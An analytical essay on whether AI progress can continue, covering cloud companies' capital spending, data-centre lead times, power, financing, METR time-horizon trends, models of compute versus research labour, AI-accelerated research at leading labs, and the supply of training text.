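Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so other companies pay for most of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives the companies' own plans in billions of dollars. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

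| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the combined total will likely reach a trillion dollars. Analysts expect $1.04 trillion on average, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies, published on the Chinese financial site 金融界 as *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

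Analysts expect the companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, which would be a record but only about 42% more than the total planned for 2026. If chip spending also grew by 42%, and chips improved by 49%, the capacity sold would grow about 2.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Compute growth would therefore slow even if the companies spent as much as expected. This estimate may be wrong because it assumes that chips take a constant share of capital spending. At Google, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of technical spending in the third quarter, and data centres made up the rest.

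### How long it takes to build

Even developers with enough money have to wait for new compute to be built. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the time between planning new compute and using it grows with the size of a single developer's investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
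| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors rarely commit to a thousandfold increase at once. They are more likely to pay for one step, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times delay each decision, and the delays add up. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. The trend at the time implied that a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch thought lead times would delay this to about 2035.

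Companies can shorten the wait in several ways. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before customers use it. Epoch accepted that a tenfold increase might add only four months, but still expected a slowdown soon.

By late 2026 the slowdown had not clearly begun. The 2025 forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but its compute spending is now growing threefold a year. Epoch found from satellite images and permits that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to about 760,000 in May 2026.

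Construction plans suggest slower growth. Epoch's list of planned sites puts the largest at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and 3.7 million in January 2028, which implies a doubling every ten months. Companies could still announce or expand other sites, but a site that doesn't yet have land and power is unlikely to become the largest by early 2028. Microsoft also cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

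Chip factories take the longest to build. The specialized machines they need, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a factory then needs more time before most of its chips work. A manufacturer that wants much more capacity in 2030 has to start building around now, before anyone knows how much compute customers will want. If it builds too little, even unlimited spending in 2029 would mostly raise chip prices.

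### Power

The leading AI systems of early 2025 drew as much electricity as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). AI worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to New York state's consumption.

Demand for power grows more slowly than compute because each generation of chips does more calculation per watt. In the largest data centres, computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power every ten. Compute has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so compute per watt has improved by about 43% a year. If the computing capacity sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold and efficiency keeps improving at that rate, the power needed for new chips will grow by about 75% a year. If total demand grew at the same pace, it would increase tenfold in about four years and equal the demand of ten New York states.

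Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre. A typical one-gigawatt site takes $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch. A developer could pay double for its electricity and hardly change the total. It is harder to get a large supply in a particular place by a particular date. Historically, large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and connecting a site to the grid also requires permits and equipment.

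Developers have responded by spreading their compute across many sites. Anthropic's programme with the data-centre company Fluidstack uses five, which together provide 1.43 gigawatts. Several of the developers already controlled land with a power connection, so work could proceed at all the sites at once. This approach gets harder as the best sites fill up. Serving customers is easy to divide between locations, but a single training run is harder to divide because its chips must exchange data constantly.

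Power is therefore more likely to delay compute growth than to stop it. The delay could be significant after 2028, because utilities have only just begun to plan the power plants and grid connections that developers will need then.

### Revenue and investors' patience

The companies paying for most of the construction are highly profitable, but their spending is growing much faster than their income. Capital spending at five large cloud companies is growing about 70% a year, while the cash their operations generate is growing 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder. If both trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

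That is roughly what happened. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative that quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. By Fitzgerald's count, those three companies and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier.

Investors reacted badly to some of the results. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in its worst trading day ever, partly because of the spending and partly because growth in Google's search business had slowed. Chittum reported that Amazon's shares fell about 7%, but Microsoft's rose 4% after its cloud business grew by 48%. At the end of October, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked a wider fall in technology shares to fears about the spending. So investors seem willing to accept very high spending when revenue visibly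 follows.

Revenue from AI is growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Together the two companies were earning close to $90 billion a year, compared with capital spending of more than $700 billion by the four cloud companies.

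That comparison makes the position look worse than it is, because cloud companies have other AI customers and their equipment lasts for years. Google expects its servers to be useful for six years, so it needs to recover only about a sixth of their cost each year, plus a return. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also told analysts that demand for compute still exceeds supply. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. If companies had already built too much, prices would be falling.

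Developers can also borrow against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's suppliers and partners raised nearly $50 billion of debt for its data centres and chips, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged. The largest deal, for $34.5 billion, works as follows.

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors and buys racks of Google's TPUs.
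2. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the payments to repay the debt.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the racks to repay investors.
4. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPUs, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same method for more than 20 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2028. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would cost about $760 billion. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

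This arrangement is risky because the guarantors depend on the same boom as the borrower. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom would lose sales just when it had to cover Anthropic's debts, and the used racks would fetch little. Lenders have become more cautious since August. By early November, the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds and the cost of insuring those bonds had both clearly risen, 金融界 reported, citing the Jefferies research. Jefferies' Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause.

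### The case for growth to 2030 and for an earlier slowdown

Analysts on average already expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies spending $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. The table compares this forecast with spending that keeps growing by 68% a year. In both cases, chips improve by 49% a year and take a constant share of the spending. New compute is the capacity sold each year, relative to 2026.

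| Year | Spending, analysts' forecast | New compute | Spending, 68% growth | New compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | 1 | $0.8 trillion | 1 |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1 | $1.3 trillion | 2.5 |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 3.4 | $2.2 trillion | 6.3 |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 4.7 | $3.7 trillion | 16 |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 7.6 | $6.2 trillion | 39 |

By 2030 the two paths differ by a factor of five. Even on the analysts' path, the world would add more than seven times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026.

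People who expect fast growth to continue can point out that forecasts of AI spending have been much too low. The average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), using figures from Reuters. Companies have also committed to purchases years ahead, with Google's commitments alone totalling $924 billion at the end of September. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, expects demand for chips and data centres to sustain the boom despite investors' doubts.

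The leading developers could also keep adding compute for a while after the industry's growth slows, by taking a larger share of its chips. Even without adding compute, a developer can make its training runs larger by using less of what it has for other work.

The first argument for a slowdown after about 2028 is that this share can't grow indefinitely. Epoch gives an example in which two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years, which would be in the first half of 2029 if they started at the end of 2025. Their growth would have to slow before then, because other companies want chips too.

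From that point the developers could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling compute with chips that improve by 49% a year, the industry would have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year. Spending of $1 trillion would rise to $2.7 trillion the next year and over $7 trillion the year after. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

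Even the slower 68% path becomes hard to believe before 2030. Its $6.2 trillion would be more than 5% of the world's current annual output, and construction of the chip factories and power plants would have to start well before AI had earned the money to pay for them. AI could conceivably produce that much value, given how fast developers' revenue is growing, but revenue would have to keep multiplying at a scale no company has yet reached, and lenders would have to count on that growth several years in advance.

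Spending will therefore probably stop growing at its recent pace before 2030, and 2028 or 2029 is a reasonable guess for when this affects the leading developers. Compute would keep growing after that, because existing data centres would stay in use and new chips would be added with better price-performance each year. But with flat spending, the amount of compute added each year would take at least 21 months to double, and longer if the gains from specialised circuits and lower precision run out. Capability would also improve more slowly, unless researchers found ways to get more from each unit of compute.

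## Can more researchers make up for slower growth in compute?

A developer short of chips could hire more researchers to find better methods, but improvements get harder to find, and testing them takes compute. Hiring alone can't grow fast enough to offset a large slowdown in compute. AI systems that do research might offset more of it, and by late 2026 they appeared to be speeding up work at the leading companies.

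### How research effort becomes progress

To test a change to a network's design, a researcher codes it, trains one small model with it and another without it, and compares their errors. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the test on larger models, because some gains disappear with scale. The developer risks using the change in an expensive training run only after these tests. People or AI agents supply the ideas, write the code and interpret the results, and every test uses compute.

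A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise to get the same result without it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said leading companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. If gains are independent they multiply, so four small ones are worth about as much as one medium one. Effective compute is compute multiplied by all the gains so far. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better methods have raised effective compute about 3.5x a year, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

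In other fields, steady progress has required more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Keeping chip density growing at the rate of Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. If AI research follows the same pattern, a fixed number of researchers with fixed compute would make slower and slower progress.

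### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

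1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the model six times on each task and scores the results automatically.
3. It fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model succeeds on 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks a quarter as long.

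*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest horizon is about one human working week, for recent models including GPT-6 Astra. Horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives an update based on much longer tasks. METR had to estimate how long people would take on some of these, so the new value is less certain than the older ones.

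The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

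A model with a week-long horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR's human testers start without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and the tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Why slower compute growth could slow everything

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of how the time horizon depends on compute. In the version below, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, A is the quality of the methods and Y is the time horizon.

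1. The horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. If 1% more effective compute raises the horizon by γ%, the horizon grows at γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
2. Methods improve through experiments, and get harder to improve as they get better. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where λ sets how much extra experiments help and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find.
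3. Methods can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. The growth rate of A must then be λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. Developers divide their compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, so E and C both grow at the same rate, g.
5. The horizon therefore grows at the rate γ(1 + λ/β)g.

Between 2019 and 2025, both compute and the horizon grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that can happen only if γ also stayed constant. If γ remains constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. Slower compute growth means both smaller training runs and fewer experiments to improve the methods.

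Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family differ in compute but use nearly the same methods. The researchers measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, the results should form parallel straight lines on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for models whose size and amount of training data were out of balance. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8.

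This test supports the model only weakly, because it covers two families and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models. The straight-line trend from 2019 to 2025 also includes the range between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are barely harder than shorter ones, so part of the measured growth may have required little improvement in ability.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Delays are also longer if the levelling-off is real, in which case models reach a one-week horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead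 of two.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

Horizons have grown much faster than the trend behind the forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By February Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66. Models have since reached a working week, or about 40 hours, which is the threshold Cotra gave a 20% chance of passing and roughly twice what the old trend implied for the end of the year.

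The drop in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 counts against the idea that compute growth alone sets the pace. It nearly doubles the growth rate, so if compute had been growing fourfold a year, under the model it would now have to grow about 15-fold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and chips were improving by about 50% a year, which together give only about 4.5-fold annual growth. The drop does not test the main prediction, because the forecast slowdown in compute has not started.

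Reinforcement learning (RL) probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers automatically, and METR's tasks are mostly of this kind. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again once RL took up a large share of training compute. Another possible cause, which the basic model leaves out, is that AI now does some of the research.

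### Adding researchers to the model

An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds labour, L, to the formula for research. Experiments and labour combine as E^(1−α) × L^α, where α is labour's weight, between 0 and 1. The horizon then grows at the rate

γ × [g + (λ/β) × ((1−α)g + α·g_L)]

where g_L is the growth rate of labour. It is easiest to work this out in doublings per year, so that fourfold growth counts as 2 and twofold growth as 1. Take λ/β = 1, equal weights for compute and labour (α = 0.5), and a research workforce that doubles every year. The table leaves out γ, which affects every row equally.

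| Case | Compute growth | Labour growth | Doublings from compute | Doublings from better methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast compute growth | 4× | 2× | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Compute slows | 2× | 2× | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Labour fully makes up for it | 2× | 16× | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI does the research | 2× | 8× | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, progress slows from 3.5 doublings a year to 2, or about 57% of its former pace. Using the γ of 0.45 from the model families, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from about 7.6 months to 13. To restore the old pace, better methods would have to contribute 2.5 doublings a year. Experiments contribute half a doubling, so labour must contribute the other two. At a weight of 0.5, that requires four doublings of labour a year, or 16-fold growth.

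To make up for slower growth in compute, a developer with 1,000 researchers would need 16,000 after one year and 256,000 after two, but OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. Even if a company could hire that many people, few of them would have the necessary skills.

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that with OpenAI's actual staff growth, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They give labour a weight of 0.67, but the original estimate gave that weight to compute, and correcting this raises the cut to about 47%. Adding human researchers therefore changes the forecast very little.

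AI systems that do research could change it more, because their numbers can grow with both compute and better methods. Suppose they do all the research, and a method that doubles effective compute also doubles the research that the same chips can do. Labour growth then equals compute growth plus algorithmic progress. If compute doubles yearly, algorithmic progress, a, in doublings per year, must satisfy a = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + a), which gives a = 2. The last row of the table shows this case, where the pace is 86% of the former one.

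By the same reasoning, progress runs away if αλ/β is 1 or more. A 1% improvement in methods adds 1% to AI labour, which improves methods by another αλ/β percent, and so on. If αλ/β is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the gains level off. Whitfill and colleagues take λ/β to be about 0.95, so αλ/β would be about 0.64 with their weight for labour and about 0.31 with the corrected one. It would come close to 1 only if progress depended almost entirely on labour and hardly at all on experiments. These figures come from a few years of data at one company, so they don't rule out runaway progress.

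### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

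The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

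If that is right, AI alone has made progress about 80% faster. In the worked example, where compute grows fourfold a year, the same speedup would raise the total from 3.5 doublings a year to 6.3, so methods would have to improve about 2.9 times as fast. With λ = 1 and equal weights, that would take about eight times the research effort.

However, the effect of such a rise would fade unless effort kept growing. The formula in the table describes steady growth. After a one-off eightfold rise, methods would at first improve 2.9 times as fast, but methods get harder to improve as they get better, so the rate would gradually return to its earlier level. One year of data is too little to tell whether Anthropic's acceleration will last. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader of the report (dprkay, 2026) found that the scores also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed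 by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

The estimate also depends on the choice of data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the stronger part of the case.

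The result still surprised some people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the model above, the acceleration compounds without limit only if αλ/β is at least 1, which METR's findings don't establish.

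METR had good reason to examine benchmark data rather than rely on what employees say. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for basing part of an earlier risk report on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up less than coding and experiments had.

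Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November OpenAI's agents could complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers used agents costing up to $23,000 a day. These costs show how much compute a company will give its agents, but they don't measure how much useful research it gets.

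*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI agents' horizons on real work with those implied by benchmarks. For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The horizon is about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 minutes on Google's, or 133 and 177 times shorter. An agent can finish nearly half of three-hour tasks and still have a short 80% horizon if it fails often enough at short ones. Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible as set, which would make the horizon look shorter than it is. But the gap is so large that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks is poor evidence that a company can hand an agent a week of its research.

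AI models are particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If agents write code quickly but people still have to choose what to investigate, those people limit the pace of research, and counting agents overstates the growth in research effort.

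### Whether labour can replace experiments

The formula used above lets labour substitute for experiments without limit. With equal weights, quadrupling labour makes up for cutting experimental compute to a quarter, however little compute remains. Real research probably has a limit, since a thousand brilliant researchers sharing one chip would mostly wait for results. The basic version of Whitfill's model assumes the opposite extreme, that progress depends only on experiments and extra labour adds nothing.

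In an article published by Epoch AI, Josephson uses past methods to distinguish improvements that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, helped small networks in 2016 and still helps large ones. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, had little obvious benefit when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew.

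Josephson and colleagues tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three of the methods, which help at any scale, gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson estimates that the Transformer gave a gain of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to methods that depend on scale. If future breakthroughs also depend on scale, researchers without much compute could keep finding modest improvements but would miss the largest ones.

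The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. Export controls limited its access to chips, yet it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million GPU-hours on more powerful chips. Better methods made up for a great deal of compute. But Josephson notes that the most important of these methods work best at scale, and DeepSeek still had far more compute than a typical university.

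Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale. This weakens the claim that every important idea needs a full-sized test, but it also means that useful small experiments have been getting larger.

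Josephson's evidence on the central point is thin. The tests used one small model and measured only its error in predicting text. The team classified methods partly from published accounts, without testing each one at several scales. The team also left out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which have produced much of the progress since 2024 and may need a different mix of labour and compute.

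Interconnects' 2025 essay *State of play of AI progress* gives a more practical reason to doubt that automation will remove the bottleneck. Researchers spend much of their time looking through data, developing intuitions and trying training runs that may not work, and leading companies have too little compute to let AI agents try such runs freely. The essay predicted a great deal of progress but no obvious acceleration. METR's findings are evidence of acceleration, at least on tasks with clear answers.

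Labour can also save compute. An agent that notices a fault an hour into a training run saves the days the run would otherwise have wasted, and OpenAI's agents are already fairly good at such checks. Better code gets more from each chip, and careful planning avoids pointless experiments. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly during the study, so the study couldn't show what AI researchers would achieve if that growth slowed. AI researchers could also run short of data for skills that are hard to grade.

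### Progress with a tenth of the compute

Simulations in 2026 with the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI development, estimated the effect of a leading company losing 90% of its research compute. The company cuts training, experiments and AI researchers in equal proportion, and its compute then stays fixed. In the median case, it takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to the next as it would with compute fixed at the original amount (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median falls to about five times.

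Progress slows by less than a factor of ten overall, because the company keeps its existing models and can go on improving its methods. At first, training adds effective compute at only a tenth of the old rate. Each new method then makes the remaining chips more productive, so the pace partly recovers. How much it recovers depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If research effort falls by a factor f, the model gives a slowdown of about (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)). The slowdown is nearly tenfold when β is very large, because new ideas are then too hard to find to help much, but only about f when β is close to zero. If β = 1, experiments and researchers have equal weights, and the workforce is unchanged, a tenfold cut in experiments reduces research effort by a factor of about 3.2, and the slowdown is about 5.6.

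The simulations give experiments almost all the weight in research, based partly on a poll of AI researchers, so they can't show whether labour could contribute more. But weighting labour and experiments equally gives nearly the same result. Even if researchers contributed as much as compute, the company would need more than five years to do what would otherwise take one.

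## Will training text run out, and can models learn from less?

Developers can buy more chips and hire more researchers, but the supply of human writing grows slowly. Web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Text will therefore become scarce compared with compute. How much that matters depends on how much a model can learn from each document. Models currently need far more language than people do.

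### How much text there is

Epoch AI estimates in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch expects developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The forecast is based on a paper of the same title by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024).

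1. Google's index, which stands in for the searchable web, holds about 250 billion pages. The 95% interval is wide, from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion.
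3. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are gone, which leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens.
4. Training on the same text several times can be worth two to five times as much text, which brings the total back to several hundred trillion.

The 300 trillion tokens therefore already include repetition. The distinct text is roughly 100 trillion tokens, and a developer can't increase the larger figure by repeating the text again.

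Villalobos and colleagues estimate demand for text by averaging two projections. One assumes that training sets keep growing at their past rate of about 2.4-fold a year. The other is the amount of text that the largest affordable training run would need at 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers deliberately use more tokens per parameter, which would make the text run out sooner. If they used five times as many, it would run out in 2027.

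The first version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that books, scientific papers and similar collections made up half of the high-quality text. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than those collections, and that models could go over the same text several times with little loss. Both findings raised the estimate even though the web had hardly changed, because the amount of usable text depends a good deal on what developers know how to use.

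None of the other sources of text is an easy substitute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social networks and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of this text would violate users' privacy and require rival companies to pool their data, and it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

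### How much text developers use

OpenAI, Google and other companies with leading closed models have often kept the size of their training sets secret, so most of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of two Chinese models. For two Korean models, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion. These totals are no higher than those of 2025, when *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 15.5 trillion, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. Open developers have less compute than the leading companies, so the largest closed training sets could be several times bigger.

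Developers often publish the size of a training set without adequately describing the subjects it covers. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documents of 41 model releases. Of the 27 releases that shared weights but not data, 23 gave the size of the training set and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the text concerns, say, welding or kidney disease.

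The documents show that ordinary web pages are becoming a smaller part of the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text alongside about 16 terabytes of mathematics, code, reasoning, planning, games and rewritten documents. Developers also share sources. About 70% of Motif 3's training text came from a collection Nvidia released, so another developer using it would have many of the same gaps in their data.

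### What a larger training run would need

Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about one in 33, at a time. This design saves compute but uses more training text. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post by Vladimir Nesov, calculates how much more.

Nesov starts from two measurements. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for a large Llama model that used all its parameters at once. A study of mixtures of experts found that a model with one in 32 parameters active needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter. Together they suggest about 240 tokens per active parameter for such a model.

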